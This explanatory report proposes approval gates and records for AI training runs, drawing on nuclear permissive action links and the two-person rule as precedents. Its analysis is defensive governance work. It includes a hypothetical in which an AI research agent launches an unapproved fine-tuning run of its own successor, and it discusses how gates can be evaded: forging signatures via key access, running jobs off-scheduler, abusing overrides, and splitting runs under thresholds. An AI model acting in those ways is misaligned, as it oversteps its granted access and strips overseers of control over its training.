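# Permissive action links and the two-person rule as precedents for approval gates on AI training

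## Approval gates and approval records

Companies make AI models in training runs, computing jobs that can occupy thousands of specialised chips. AI systems now help run these jobs. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) cites an OpenAI employee who says the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running experiments under human direction. Since 2024, scientists and campaigners have drafted rules that would bar an AI system from improving itself or building a successor without a human's approval. Enforcing such a rule requires a way to verify that a human approved.

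An approval gate is a technical control that stops an action from starting until someone presents valid authorization. An approval record is evidence that someone approved an action, which others can check after the action has begun. The best-known precedents for control in advance come from nuclear weapons. A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock built into a weapon that prevents arming without the right code. The two-person rule requires at least two qualified people to be present for a task, each able to spot a wrong act by the other.

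AI training has no settled equivalent of permissive action links or the two-person rule. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow progress deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. An approval gate on training runs would be one such tool.

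### What the red lines ask for

A red line here is an agreed limit on what AI systems may do or how people may use them. The wording on self-improvement that later drafts echo comes from a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. Signatories of the resulting statement included the Turing Award-winning neural network researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, as Silicon UK reported in *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. The first limit in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is that an AI system must not "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The signatories counted creating new systems "of similar or greater abilities" as copying, so the limit also covers an AI agent that trains a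 successor.

Two months later, ministers meeting in Seoul warned of severe risks from AI systems able or inclined to evade human oversight, for example through "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission" ("The World and Japan" Database, 2024). The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched in September 2025, lists as one possible red line a ban on systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization".

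These phrases are not quite interchangeable. All three concern what a system is able to do as well as what it has done, but the Seoul ministers were describing a risk, while the Beijing and Global Call wordings are prohibitions. A system with the access it needs to launch a training run on its own would violate either prohibition even if it had never launched one, and approval records would not change that. Taken literally, the scientists' wording calls for a gate. It also calls for human "assistance", a word missing from the later texts, and it is arguable whether someone who approves a run by clicking a button has assisted.

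Yet the enforcement measures in the same documents rely mostly on records. The Beijing signatories wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Registration lets a government know about a run but does not by itself stop it. The signatories also wanted controls on the distribution and operation of dangerous models, but these work only once a model exists. The Global Call's organisers similarly ask for "robust, auditable verification mechanisms" and an independent body to oversee them.

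Governments have since used more general language. On 21 September 2026, leaders and ministers from twenty countries and the President of the European Commission wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". Their statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, proposes an international institution able to "enable verification" but does not require anyone to approve a training run. In November, six states and ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Prime Minister of Canada. They committed to safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent third-party evaluation. An evaluator can determine what a model is able to do without learning who authorized its training run.

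Civil society groups want firmer limits. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) calls for limiting recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human guidance, until developers can do it safely. Its signatories object that companies now "set, measure, and judge their own limits", and want governments to set a common threshold that outsiders can verify.

### When each one acts and how it fails

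To act before a run starts, a gate needs a way to recognise that the run is about to begin, a list of the people whose approval counts, and the approval itself in a form that software can check. The software cannot use judgement to interpret a vague rule, so any vagueness will cause it to wrongly stop jobs or wrongly let them through.

An auditor working from records has more time and can read the code, interview the people involved and examine the finished model. But the auditor needs a complete list of training runs, because nobody can notice a missing approval for a run they don't know about. Getting that list is a weak point today. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the rules in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, where a new administration revoked the relevant order in January 2025. It found that all of them relied on developers'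 own figures for the computing power they used. None had an independent technical means of checking those figures or whether developers had disclosed every relevant run.

Gates and records also fail in different ways. A gate usually fails by blocking legitimate work, because the person with the key is on a plane or the server that checks approvals is down. Expensive chips then sit idle, or an urgent repair to a faulty model is delayed until morning. Such delays lead organisations to build an emergency override, which lets people act without the usual authorization when waiting would be dangerous but also needs its own controls. People can also bypass a gate by running the job on machines it does not cover.

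An approval record can be missing for innocent reasons, as when a manager agrees to a run in conversation and nobody writes it down. A record can also be forged to show an approval that nobody gave, or it can carry a false date. Backdating is probably the most awkward of these for an auditor, since the approver is real and will confirm the approval if asked.

Ansari sorts hardware controls into monitoring (detecting what chips are doing), verification (proving that claims of compliance are true) and enforcement (constraining or penalising those who do not comply). Approval records depend on monitoring and verification, and a gate is a form of enforcement. These categories do not separate records from gates exactly, because Ansari's enforcement also includes penalties, which can follow from a record. Ansari also argues that governance hardware should aim to be tamper-evident, meaning that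 interference leaves a detectable trace, because absolute tamper-proofing is the wrong standard. This makes gates and records more alike. If a determined owner can break a gate but not secretly, the owner can go ahead with the run but others will find out, much as they would with a record.

The choice between a gate and a record depends largely on how much damage can happen between the act and its discovery. If a company finds an unapproved model a month late and the model never left its servers, it can delete the files and little may be lost. If someone has copied the model elsewhere, deleting the company's files won't remove the copy. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) recommend reserving controls based on computing power for risks that justify intervention in advance, and leaving small-scale computing alone. One mechanism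 they explore is multiparty control of risky training runs, which would require several parties to consent before a run could proceed. They disagree among themselves about which of the mechanisms they explore would be desirable.

Approval records also deter people who expect to answer for what they did. That expectation may well restrain the staff who decide how much access an AI agent gets, but it would be rash to count on it to restrain the agent.

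### How software checks an approval

A training run is one continuous job that sets or changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. The term covers the original training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. It also includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the developer scores the model's attempts at a task and training adjusts the parameters towards higher scores. Sastry and colleagues note that the original training takes the most computing power. A rule with a computing-power threshold high enough to cover only that stage would therefore exempt a good deal of fine-tuning, including fine-tuning that changes what a model can do.

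Training runs take place on clusters, large groups of chips that work as a single system. Software called a scheduler assigns the cluster's chips to jobs. A researcher, or a program acting for one, submits a request naming the code to run and the number of chips it needs, and the scheduler starts the job when enough chips are free. The scheduler is a natural place for an approval gate because every job on a well-run cluster passes through it.

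The usual tool for proving approval to software is a digital signature, a code made with a private key that anyone with the matching public key can check but not forge. The keyholder, the person or body whose signature counts towards an authorization, keeps the private key secret and publishes the other. Two operations do the work:

- Sign(private key, message) produces a signature.
- Verify(public key, message, signature) returns yes or no.

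A digital signature is valid only for the exact message that was signed, so verification fails if anyone alters even one character afterward. Unlike a password, which works for any request its user makes, a signature on a request for ten chips cannot be reused on a request for ten thousand.

Someone could submit the same request twice, so that an approval for a run in March would open the gate again in April. A nonce, which is a number used only once, prevents this. The scheduler generates a new random number for each request, the keyholder signs the request and the number together, and the scheduler removes the number from its list when the job starts. A second attempt with the same signature fails because the number is no longer on the list. One chip design that Ansari describes does this in hardware. Its circuits generate nonces and check licences, which are signed messages that permit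 a chip to do a stated amount of work.

### Genuine, applicable and wise

People who say that a training run "had human approval" may mean that the authorization was genuine, that it covered that run, or that giving it was a good decision. Debates about red lines tend to conflate these claims, and an approval gate helps much more with some of them than with others.

Signature verification makes it easy to confirm that an authorization is genuine, as long as only the keyholder controls the private key. An AI agent with access to the machine that stores the key can produce a valid signature without any human approval.

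A gate can only partly verify that an authorization covers a particular run. The scheduler can compare the signed request with what it can measure, such as the number of chips and the exact version of the code. It cannot determine whether the code matches its description, or whether five modest runs add up to one large run that nobody would have approved. Ansari lists several ways developers might stay under a computing threshold, including distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, and splitting training across reporting boundaries.

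A more basic problem is deciding which runs need approval. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an article for the Institute for Security and Technology, asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement. Under the Beijing wording, a nightly job that makes a model slightly better at sorting emails might count as a system improving itself if the model set up the job. The Global Call wording excludes such cases with the word "significantly", so whoever writes the gate's software would have to set a numerical threshold for it.

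A signature is no evidence that an approval was wise. A manager who signs forty requests without reading them still produces forty genuine approvals, each matched to its run. The Beijing signatories plainly wanted more than this, since they put the onus on developers to show through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems would not cross the lines. A company could configure a gate to stay shut until an evaluator has signed off on that evidence, but the evaluator would still have to judge how good the evidence is.

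### A fine-tuning job at two in the morning

Suppose a company requires its head of research to approve any fine-tuning job on more than 100 chips. At two in the morning, an AI research agent finishes a batch of experiments and submits a job that would use 500 chips for eight hours to fine-tune a copy of the model the agent runs on. No human has approved it. If the job produces a more capable model, this is exactly the case the Beijing signatories described.

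If the company relies on records alone, the scheduler confirms that the agent's account may use the cluster, finds 500 free chips and starts the job. It logs the account, the time and the size of the job. The approval field is blank, but the software doesn't check it. If the company uses a gate, the scheduler finds no valid signature, leaves the job in the queue and notifies the head of research, who is asleep. Other approved jobs can use the chips in the meantime, but if this one was harmless, the company has lost most of a night's work on it.

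Without the gate, the run continues until ten. An engineer who comes in at nine may notice it and shut it down. Otherwise it finishes, and the new model sits in storage, where the agent may be able to load it. With the gate, the run does not start until the head of research reads the request and signs it. The gate adds very little after that, because the head of research has reviewed only the request. If the code then does something the request did not describe, the company will learn of it only through separate monitoring, which it would need with or without the gate.

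The next audit comes two months later. The auditor compares the scheduler's log with the file of approvals and, if the run is in the sample being checked, finds that it has no approval. The company can then delete the model and reduce the agent's access, but the model has existed for two months by then, and engineers may have built others from it. The head of research may also have noticed the gap the morning after the run and added an approval with the previous day's date, in which case the auditor would see a complete file.

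Backdating of that kind gains nothing under a gate, because the job cannot start until the signature exists. Every run that a gate admits leaves an approval record, a signed request with its nonce, which the auditor can verify with the public key. The auditor still has to look for runs that never passed through the gate, on machines outside the scheduler's control or by way of the emergency override. Evidence of those runs has to come from elsewhere, such as a cloud provider's billing data or a building's electricity use. Ansari rates both as usable today, but cautions that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate simulation.

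## How permissive action links lock a nuclear weapon

In the late 1950s the United States began placing nuclear weapons with the forces of its allies in the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), although American law forbade any foreign government to possess one. It got around this through "custody", under which the ally owned the aircraft or missile and American soldiers kept charge of the bomb or warhead until war came. The word does not appear in the Atomic Energy Act, according to *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), an internal Pentagon account by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy). NATO's military headquarters took it to mean that nobody could get hold of a weapon without authorization except by force, but nobody specified how much force. Permissive action links (PALs) were developed after the discovery that very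 little force might be enough.

### The inspection of 1960

In 1958, Defense Department officials assured Congress that the nuclear parts would stay separate from the aircraft and missiles meant to carry them. In January 1960, General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, decided to put allied strike forces on quick reaction alert, with complete weapons already loaded. Congress heard about it only after the new procedures took effect that July.

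In November and December, a group from the congressional committee that oversaw the nuclear programme visited fifteen installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. Representative Chet Holifield led the group, and the physicist Harold Agnew was one of the committee's consultants. According to a later account, the inspectors found an aircraft at a German airfield with live nuclear weapons aboard and a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American custody was a lone eighteen-year-old sentry on the tarmac with a carbine. When someone asked how he would stop the pilot from taking off without orders, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

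The details of that story are hazy, but Holifield described much the same situation in a closed hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), which he then chaired. He said the United States had technical custody of the weapons but for all practical purposes had turned them over to friendly nations. Some of the missiles took two keys to launch, one held by an American custodian and the other by an allied officer. Even for those, the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy) wrote that American custody "hung by the thin thread" of one key.

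The worry was about coups as well as reckless pilots. Turkey had a military coup in 1960, and the committee's staff told the State Department that Norstad had twice come close to ordering every weapon out of the country. According to documents collected by the National Security Archive (2019), Norstad denied this and said that officers had only checked whether the routine evacuation plans were up to date. By one account, the French government ordered the detonation of one of its own nuclear devices in Algeria during the generals' revolt against Charles de Gaulle, to keep the army from getting it.

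Agnew suggested an electronic device with a master control in American hands, so that anyone who seized a weapon in what Holifield called a "Colonel's Revolt" could not use it. The committee's report reached the President in February 1961. It recommended a PAL on all weapons in NATO Europe and accused the State and Defense Departments of failing to comply with the intent of the Atomic Energy Act. The committee thought the government should ask Congress to change the law if it wanted to share possession of the weapons with its allies.

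### What Kennedy ordered

The report arrived a few weeks after President John F. Kennedy took office. In May 1961 he stopped further dispersal of weapons for allied forces while his advisers reviewed NATO strategy. He let dispersal resume in April 1962, with conditions, and directed the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that made the weapons, to produce PALs as soon as it could.

His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, then worked out what the available equipment could do and what it would cost. In a memo attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), Wiesner listed four objectives for a lock, each technically harder than the one before:

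1. Stopping a single psychotic individual.
2. Meeting the legal and political requirements of American control.
3. Preventing American or allied troops from using a weapon without authority in a crisis or in battle.
4. Making a weapon useless to an organised group or a foreign power that took it by force.

Wiesner thought existing safeguards already partly achieved the first. On the third, he claimed only that the locks available in 1962 would "deter" troops from unauthorized use. He thought the fourth could not be achieved until someone developed a weapon that would destroy itself if an intruder tried to get past the lock.

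He offered five programmes. The smallest covered only the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the bombs for allied aircraft on alert. It would have cost about $3 million and been finished by June 1963. The next two extended the locks to the other weapons set aside for allied forces, and the fourth to most of those for American forces in Europe. The fifth added American weapons based in Britain and those for attack aircraft on carriers in European waters. It would have cost about $23 million and been finished in August 1964.

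On 6 June 1962 Kennedy chose the fifth option. His order committed the government to buy suitable devices for all nuclear weapons that it had dispersed, or would later disperse, to NATO commands, "for both non-U.S. and U.S. forces". He told the Secretary of Defense to submit an installation schedule and to consult the Secretary of State about the political problems of assigning some weapons to American troops and others to allies. He also wanted urgent research on more advanced locks.

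The first locks were of several kinds because the programme was rushed and the weapons differed. Longer-range missiles and most aircraft bombs were to get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number. Bombs that could not easily take one would have a mechanical combination lock over the socket for an arming plug, a removable part that the weapon needed to work. The plugs for these bombs, and for short-range missiles and artillery shells, would go into safes designed to destroy their contents. Wiesner proposed nothing for the Davy Crockett, because it was so small and so likely to end up near the front line that none of the equipment suited it.

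Wiesner wrote that any level of command could hold the code to a locked weapon. In an emergency, the government could give the code to the American custodian beside the weapon, which would restore exactly the readiness and control that existed before the lock was fitted. He meant this to reassure people who feared the locks would slow them down. It also means that the number of locked weapons is poor evidence of how tightly a government controls them, unless one also knows where the codes are held.

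### From combination locks to category F

A permissive action link (PAL) prevents someone who has a nuclear weapon from using it without a numeric code. A soldier may have the weapon, the aircraft and the training, but a headquarters elsewhere sends the code only with an order. The code works like a password rather than a digital signature.

Nuclear weapons also contain safety devices that guard against accidental detonation in a fire or crash. These devices respond only to a signal that is very unlikely to arise by chance, and the signal need not be secret. A PAL, however, has to withstand someone trying to find its code or bypass the lock.

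Bypassing the lock was the bigger problem. The earliest PALs were attached to a weapon's electrical circuits, and designers soon saw that a technically competent thief could work around them. They put later locks deep inside the weapon, where nobody could reach them without taking much of it apart. They also gave up on making the lock indestructible and looked for ways to make tampering disable the weapon. Scientists at the Livermore laboratory in California worked on such a weapon from 1961, and by 1964 they had shown that the idea worked. According to *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (Feaver, 1987), a bypass attempt or too many false codes on the most advanced types makes the weapon unusable until the factory rebuilds it. Experts of the time believed that even a thief with a full set of drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not detonate one without the code. Writing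 about a decade earlier, an American admiral more cautiously described PALs as a way to reduce the probability of an unauthorized detonation.

That confidence rests on tests that outsiders cannot inspect, because the inner workings of PALs remain secret. Public accounts do agree fairly well on what each type could do from the user's side, and they list no category E.

| Type | Length of code | What was new |
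|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | 3 digits, later 4 | Two people could each hold half of a 4-digit code |
| Category A, for missiles | 4 digits (5 in some accounts) | An electromechanical switch, which crews opened with a portable device |
| Category B, for bombs | Not reported | Crews could operate it from the cockpit, check a code, relock the weapon and change the code; later models limited wrong tries |
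| Category C, possibly a late form of B | 6 digits | Too many wrong codes disabled the weapon |
| Category D | 6 digits | One weapon accepted several codes with different effects |
| Category F | 12 digits | Otherwise much like D |

A limit on wrong tries matters more than the length of the code. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, and a patient thief could try them all if there were no limit. If the weapon shuts down after five wrong codes (the real figure is not public), the thief's chance of guessing correctly is 5 in 10,000, or 1 in 2,000. With six digits it is 1 in 200,000, and with twelve it is 1 in 200 billion.

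Splitting a code between two people guards against one of them acting alone, but it weakens the protection against guessing. Someone who knows two digits of a four-digit code has only 100 values left to try. They could try them all in an evening on a mechanical lock with no limit on tries, and a limit of five would still leave them a 1 in 20 chance of success. Someone who knows half of a twelve-digit code has a million values left, so five tries give them a 1 in 200,000 chance. Splitting the code therefore protects a weapon with a long code and a limit on tries much better than it protected the combination locks that first used split codes.

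Category B introduced the ability to change a code, so a leaked code could be made useless. Until someone resets the lock, the leaked code still works.

Category D allowed a single transmission to unlock a whole group of weapons. It also accepted training codes, which gave a realistic response in an exercise without unlocking anything, and codes that disabled the weapon. Group codes are useful to a headquarters under attack, which may have time for only one message. They also make a leak more dangerous, because anyone who learns the code can unlock every weapon in the group. Wiesner had noted in 1962 that using different numbers for different weapons would increase control but complicate communications.

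### Always and never

A government wants its nuclear weapons always to work when it gives the order and never to work otherwise. Giles David Arceneaux of the University of Colorado calls this "always/never dilemma" a fundamental problem for every nuclear command system. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019) credits the term to Peter Feaver and says that each nuclear-armed state has balanced the two goals slightly differently, and that these balances have shifted over time.

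The American Joint Chiefs of Staff leaned towards "always". They argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and they considered the weapons in Europe safe enough for the forces' mission there. Engineers first called the device a "prescribed" action link. As a small concession to the Joint Chiefs, the programme's backers changed "prescribed" to "permissive", hoping it would sound less restrictive. Holifield was still using the old name in September 1962.

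At that month's hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, explained the military's fear that locks introduced too hastily could in effect disarm American troops. He accepted that locks were useful where foreigners might get hold of a weapon. But communications in a nuclear war would be "tenuous", and if an explosion destroyed the headquarters that held the codes, troops could find their weapons inoperative. His concern about communications had some basis, as Holifield recalled a NATO base that depended on commercial and local telephone lines to reach Norstad in Paris.

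By then the committee also had misgivings. Its members had wanted locks to protect against sabotage, espionage and seizure abroad, and they objected when the administration extended them to weapons on American ships and in purely American hands. Officials had defended the extension by saying that the alliance should have one set of rules. Holifield replied that Congress had meant each country's case to be judged on its merits. This change of position is hard to reconcile with the committee's own report, which had asked for PALs on all weapons in NATO Europe, but it shows that generals were not the only ones worried about "always".

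The military slowly came to accept the locks because they gave it more freedom to move weapons. Weapons kept in a few well-guarded depots are easy to protect from thieves, but an enemy can easily destroy them. Spreading them over many sites makes them harder to destroy but puts them in the hands of many more people, closer to the front. With a lock on each weapon, commanders could disperse them in a crisis and still control their use.

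Some invented figures show how this could favour "always" as well as "never". Suppose 90 per cent of weapons work when properly used. If half of them would survive an enemy attack on the depots, the owner can count on 45 per cent. If dispersal raises survival to 80 per cent, but each weapon now needs a code that has an 80 per cent chance of arriving, the owner can count on 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 58 per cent. The owner is better off even though some codes fail to arrive. If the code has only a 60 per cent chance of arriving, the gain disappears. Lemnitzer's complaint about communications was therefore compatible with the later argument for dispersal, which became more persuasive as the radio links improved.

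According to an article in War on the Rocks, American safeguards concentrate on the period before the President authorizes any nuclear use, and PALs exist mainly to keep weapons safe in transit and storage. Commanders need room to adapt once a war has begun, and the article concludes that no command system can reconcile that with tight control, even with better radios. Procedures for B-1 bombers on alert reflected this difficulty. Ground crews had to unlock the PALs before take-off, so a separate coded switch on the aircraft kept the crew from releasing the weapons until another authorization arrived.

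### Locks in Europe after 1962

It took many years for Kennedy's order to put a lock on every weapon. Some PALs were in place by the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, four months after the decision to buy them, but the Jupiter missiles in Turkey had none, even though they had been in the smallest and most urgent of Wiesner's five programmes. Control over those missiles still depended on the American commander there, whom the Joint Chiefs, on Kennedy's instructions, ordered to destroy them if anyone tried to launch them without the President's explicit permission.

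The PAL project received the highest national priority in March 1963, according to The President and the Bomb's *Document Library*, an online collection on presidential control of nuclear weapons. But the US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on PALs for long-range missiles based in the United States until a feasibility report was ready.

In July 1974 Greece's military rulers backed a coup in Cyprus, and Turkey invaded the island. Both countries were NATO members with American nuclear weapons on their soil. During an armed conflict between two NATO members that year, almost certainly these two, the Secretary of Defense learned that many tactical weapons had no PAL, according to one account. Some commanders in those countries wanted the weapons. The National Security Archive records that Henry Kissinger, then Secretary of State, assured the British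 foreign secretary by telephone that the weapons in Greece and Turkey "had been secured", but the published summary does not explain how.

The next year, after Congress had cut off military aid to Turkey over the invasion, the Turkish government began closing American bases. General George Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told President Gerald Ford that "a couple of Turks" had wandered into certain areas, presumably where the weapons were. Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger planned to avoid an incident by having American officials tell the Turks that there had been some mistake and take the weapons out. A good lock would have made the situation less dangerous, but evidently not safe enough to leave the weapons where they were.

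PAL deployment was completed in about 1976. Some of the devices counted must have been very simple, because Feaver reports that about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still relied on mechanical locks in 1981. Wiesner had proposed these combination locks nineteen years earlier as an interim measure until better ones were ready. They lacked the tamper protection of categories D and F.

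The stockpile is now much smaller. Majnemer estimates in *A Nuclear Veto?* that about 100 American bombs remain in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey, and that all of them have PALs. An ally's aircraft can deliver one only after the United States has authorized its use and released the weapon.

Permissive action links are permanent hardware, but they enforce only American consent. Under a 1962 agreement with Italy, the United States may use the weapons stored there only if both governments agree, but Majnemer finds no lock that would let Italy block their use. An Italian refusal would therefore depend on the United States keeping its promise and on what Italy could do at the time. Where Italian pilots are to deliver the bombs, as at Ghedi, the Italian government can order them not to fly. At Aviano, where American aircraft would carry the bombs, it would have to close its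 airspace or physically obstruct an ally's forces.

### Ships, submarines and Britain

The programme that Kennedy chose in 1962 included weapons for carrier aircraft, but the US Navy largely went without PALs. Its weapons at sea were unlikely to be captured, no foreign troops had custody of them, and a submerged submarine is hard to reach by radio. Certain weapons, such as nuclear depth charges, had PALs, but sailors activated them only when the weapons came ashore. The procedure for launching a submarine's missiles involved several keys, announcements over the public address system and most of the people on board. The Navy later added a coded control system to its submarines, apparently similar to the switches on bombers.

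Britain went further and kept codes out of its submarine force entirely. Its ministers have said little in public about why. In 1976 the Labour MP Frank Allaun asked the defence secretary, Roy Mason, to fit electronic locks like the American ones to the warheads of the Polaris submarine missiles. Mason replied only that existing measures already ensured that nobody could use the warheads by accident or without the Prime Minister's authority, as recorded in Hansard (1976). When Lord Kennet asked about the newer Trident missiles, the government replied in Hansard (1995) that it did not comment in detail on such arrangements, but that the deterrent was "fully operationally independent". In July 2026 a minister again declined to describe how the country secures the weapons, citing national security, in the UK Parliament's *Nuclear Weapons* (2026).

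Gower (2019), a retired rear admiral who was the Ministry of Defence's senior policy officer for nuclear command, gives a fuller explanation in *United Kingdom*. He traces the absence of PALs to Britain's policy for an overwhelming attack, since the country is small enough for one to destroy the government and everyone with authority to give an order. Every new Prime Minister writes a letter to the commander of each missile submarine. The letter stays sealed unless the commander concludes, after a long series of checks, that such an attack has taken place. The Prime Minister may or may not order retaliation in the letter, and an enemy who cannot know which has reason to hold back. If the missiles needed a code from London, destroying London would make the letter worthless, so the system has no PALs, "either physical or electronic".

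The British system therefore gives priority to being able to launch in the worst case, and relies on people to prevent an unauthorized launch. When the Prime Minister orders a launch, two specially authenticated operators handle the message at every stage. On the submarine, two officers, neither of them the commanding officer, check that the message is genuine and decode it with two separate sets of cryptographic material. In peacetime, the missiles have no targets set and are at several days' notice to fire, so the delay is a further safeguard. But Gower acknowledges that each submarine sails with all the information it needs to launch. A crew member who wanted to launch without authorization would have to persuade or deceive the others, and this is what prevents it.

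## The two-person rule and the Minuteman launch codes

A British submariner who wanted to launch a missile without authority would need other people's help. The US Air Force applies the same idea in a written rule, the Two-Person Concept, for everyone who works on nuclear weapons, their delivery systems or the parts it designates as critical. Crews of the Minuteman, the US long-range missile kept in underground silos, are subject to both that rule and a coded lock. A former launch officer and the Air Force disagree about whether the lock did anything before 1977.

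### What the rule asks of each person

The rule is in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020). "Surety" here means, roughly, safety, security and control taken together. A team has at least two members. The commander authorizes each of them, and a supervisor verifies that each one:

- holds certification under the Personnel Reliability Assurance Program, which screens people for mental, physical and personal fitness to work with nuclear weapons;
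- knows the surety requirements of the task;
- can promptly detect an incorrect act or an unauthorized procedure;
- has completed surety training;
- has an assignment to do that particular task.

A checker, unlike a bystander, must be able to detect a wrong act. A guard who watches a technician rewire a missile without knowing which wire goes where could testify afterwards but could not stop a mistake. An electrician who lacks the qualifications to be a checker may still come in to do a job, but only when escorted by a full team of two people who can recognise a wrong act.

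The rule applies inside no-lone zones, areas where at least two authorized people must be present during any task. Staff post signs at the zones' entrances inside a building but not outside it, presumably because outdoor signs would help an intruder find the zones.

A violation occurs when someone alone in a no-lone zone has the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, weapon system or critical component, whether or not there is evidence that they touched anything. If a technician spends five minutes alone within reach of a missile's guidance set, anyone who notices must report it, even if nothing is wrong with it.

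The same test permits some harmless lapses. In a team of three or more, one member can use a lavatory inside the zone, out of the others' sight, as long as the lavatory gives no access to anything important and the others know where their colleague is. A momentary breach doesn't count as a violation if nobody had the chance to do harm.

Team members must step in at once to stop a wrong act and report departures from the rule. For military personnel, failing to do so is an offence under the Uniform Code of Military Justice.

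An emergency that immediately threatens people's safety or a weapon's security suspends the two-person rule. War exercises do not qualify. The exception lets one person put out a fire or guard a damaged weapon, but it does not let anyone use the weapon. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Weapon Systems* (1996), which also applied in wartime, a commander could depart from a specific rule in an emergency but could not fire a missile without an authenticated order.

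### What changed in 2020

Until 2020, the two-person rule had its own instruction, the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), whose stated purpose was to "make sure that a lone individual cannot" perform a wrong act. The 2020 version aims to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such an act. The Air Force's summary of changes describes the merger of several instructions but gives no reason for the new wording. The new wording is more realistic, since a second person can look away, and it gives detection the same weight as prevention.

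The conditions on team members barely changed, apart from the added commander's authorization and supervisor's check. Staff must now report any emergency in which they set the rule aside. The new version excludes some people from teams with access to a weapon because of what they know. They include people cleared for Sigma 14, an Energy Department category covering ways someone might set off a weapon without authority.

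The 2020 instruction also added an exception for maintenance in underground missile launch centres. Once staff have removed every critical component, one qualified person may watch the door alone. Two padlocks secure the entrance. In one version of the arrangement, the person at the door knows one combination and the maintenance team knows the other, so neither can open both. The team also closes the door with a numbered seal and confirms the number with somebody at another site. Staff may not keep unused seals on site, because someone could use one to replace a broken seal. The Air Force has, in effect, replaced the second person at the door with hardware, as it did on a larger scale in the 1970s.

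### Keys and votes

A Minuteman squadron has fifty missiles and five launch control centres, each with a crew of two and primary responsibility for ten missiles. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes the launch procedure in the older centres. The crew heard a coded message over a loudspeaker, verified that it was authentic and unlocked a small red safe that held two launch keys. Each officer put a key into a different console. The officers had to turn the two switches in unison, and the switches were 12 feet (about 3.7 metres) apart so that one person could not turn both.

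In the mid-1990s the Air Force replaced the consoles with a single one where the officers sit side by side, according to Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)*. A launch now requires operating the launch switch and three other switches at the same moment. This takes four hands, so two people must still take part even though they no longer sit far apart.

A successful key turn sends the missiles a "launch vote". A launch normally needs votes from two crews in separate centres, although *Launching Missiles*, from the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force, lists an airborne command post as an alternative source of the second vote. An Air Force code controller quoted in Wiese's *The myth of the big red button* points out that voting also lets several centres override one that tries to block an authorized launch.

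There is an exception for a war in which only one centre survives. Blair (2008), in *Blair on The Ever-Ready Nuclear Misileer*, notes that a single crew's vote can launch up to all fifty missiles if no other crew acts to stop it. To limit this danger, the Air Force's 1996 safety rules required at least two centres to monitor each missile and be able to cancel a launch command. Any crew that saw a command it had no order for had to start cancelling it immediately. A timer delayed the effect of a single vote by at least 30 minutes on one version of the equipment and at least six hours on another.

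A launch therefore usually requires the second crew's agreement. When only one vote has arrived, however, it is enough for the second crew to stay silent until the timer runs out. Blair lists reasons why a crew might stay silent when it should object, including confusion, negligence and sabotage.

### When both checkers miss

A second checker helps most when the two make their mistakes independently. Suppose that two officers each examine an incoming launch order, and that each would fail to notice a forgery with probability p. Let r be the correlation between their failures. It is 0 when one officer's failure is no guide to the other's, and 1 when they always miss the same forgeries. The probability that both miss is

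p² + r·p(1 − p)

The p² term is the chance that two independent officers would both miss. The other term is the covariance of the two failures, the extra probability that comes from their tendency to fail together. It equals the correlation multiplied by p(1 − p), the variance of each failure. The results below use an invented miss rate of 5 per cent for each officer.

| Correlation (r) | Chance that both miss | Improvement over one officer |
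|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 20-fold |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | About 7-fold |
| 0.25 | 1.4% | About 3.5-fold |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | About 1.9-fold |
| 1 | 5% | None |

Dividing the formula by p gives the chance that the second officer misses a forgery that the first has missed, which is p + r(1 − p). At a correlation of 0.5, this is 52.5 per cent. The second officer still catches 95 per cent of all forgeries, but misses more than half of those that the first has missed.

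Making two officers' misses less correlated can help more than making each officer more skilled. If each officer has a miss rate of 5 per cent and the correlation between their misses is 0.5, both miss 2.6 per cent of the time. Training that halved each officer's miss rate would lower that joint rate to 1.3 per cent. Cutting the correlation to 0.1 without changing the individual miss rates would lower it to 0.7 per cent.

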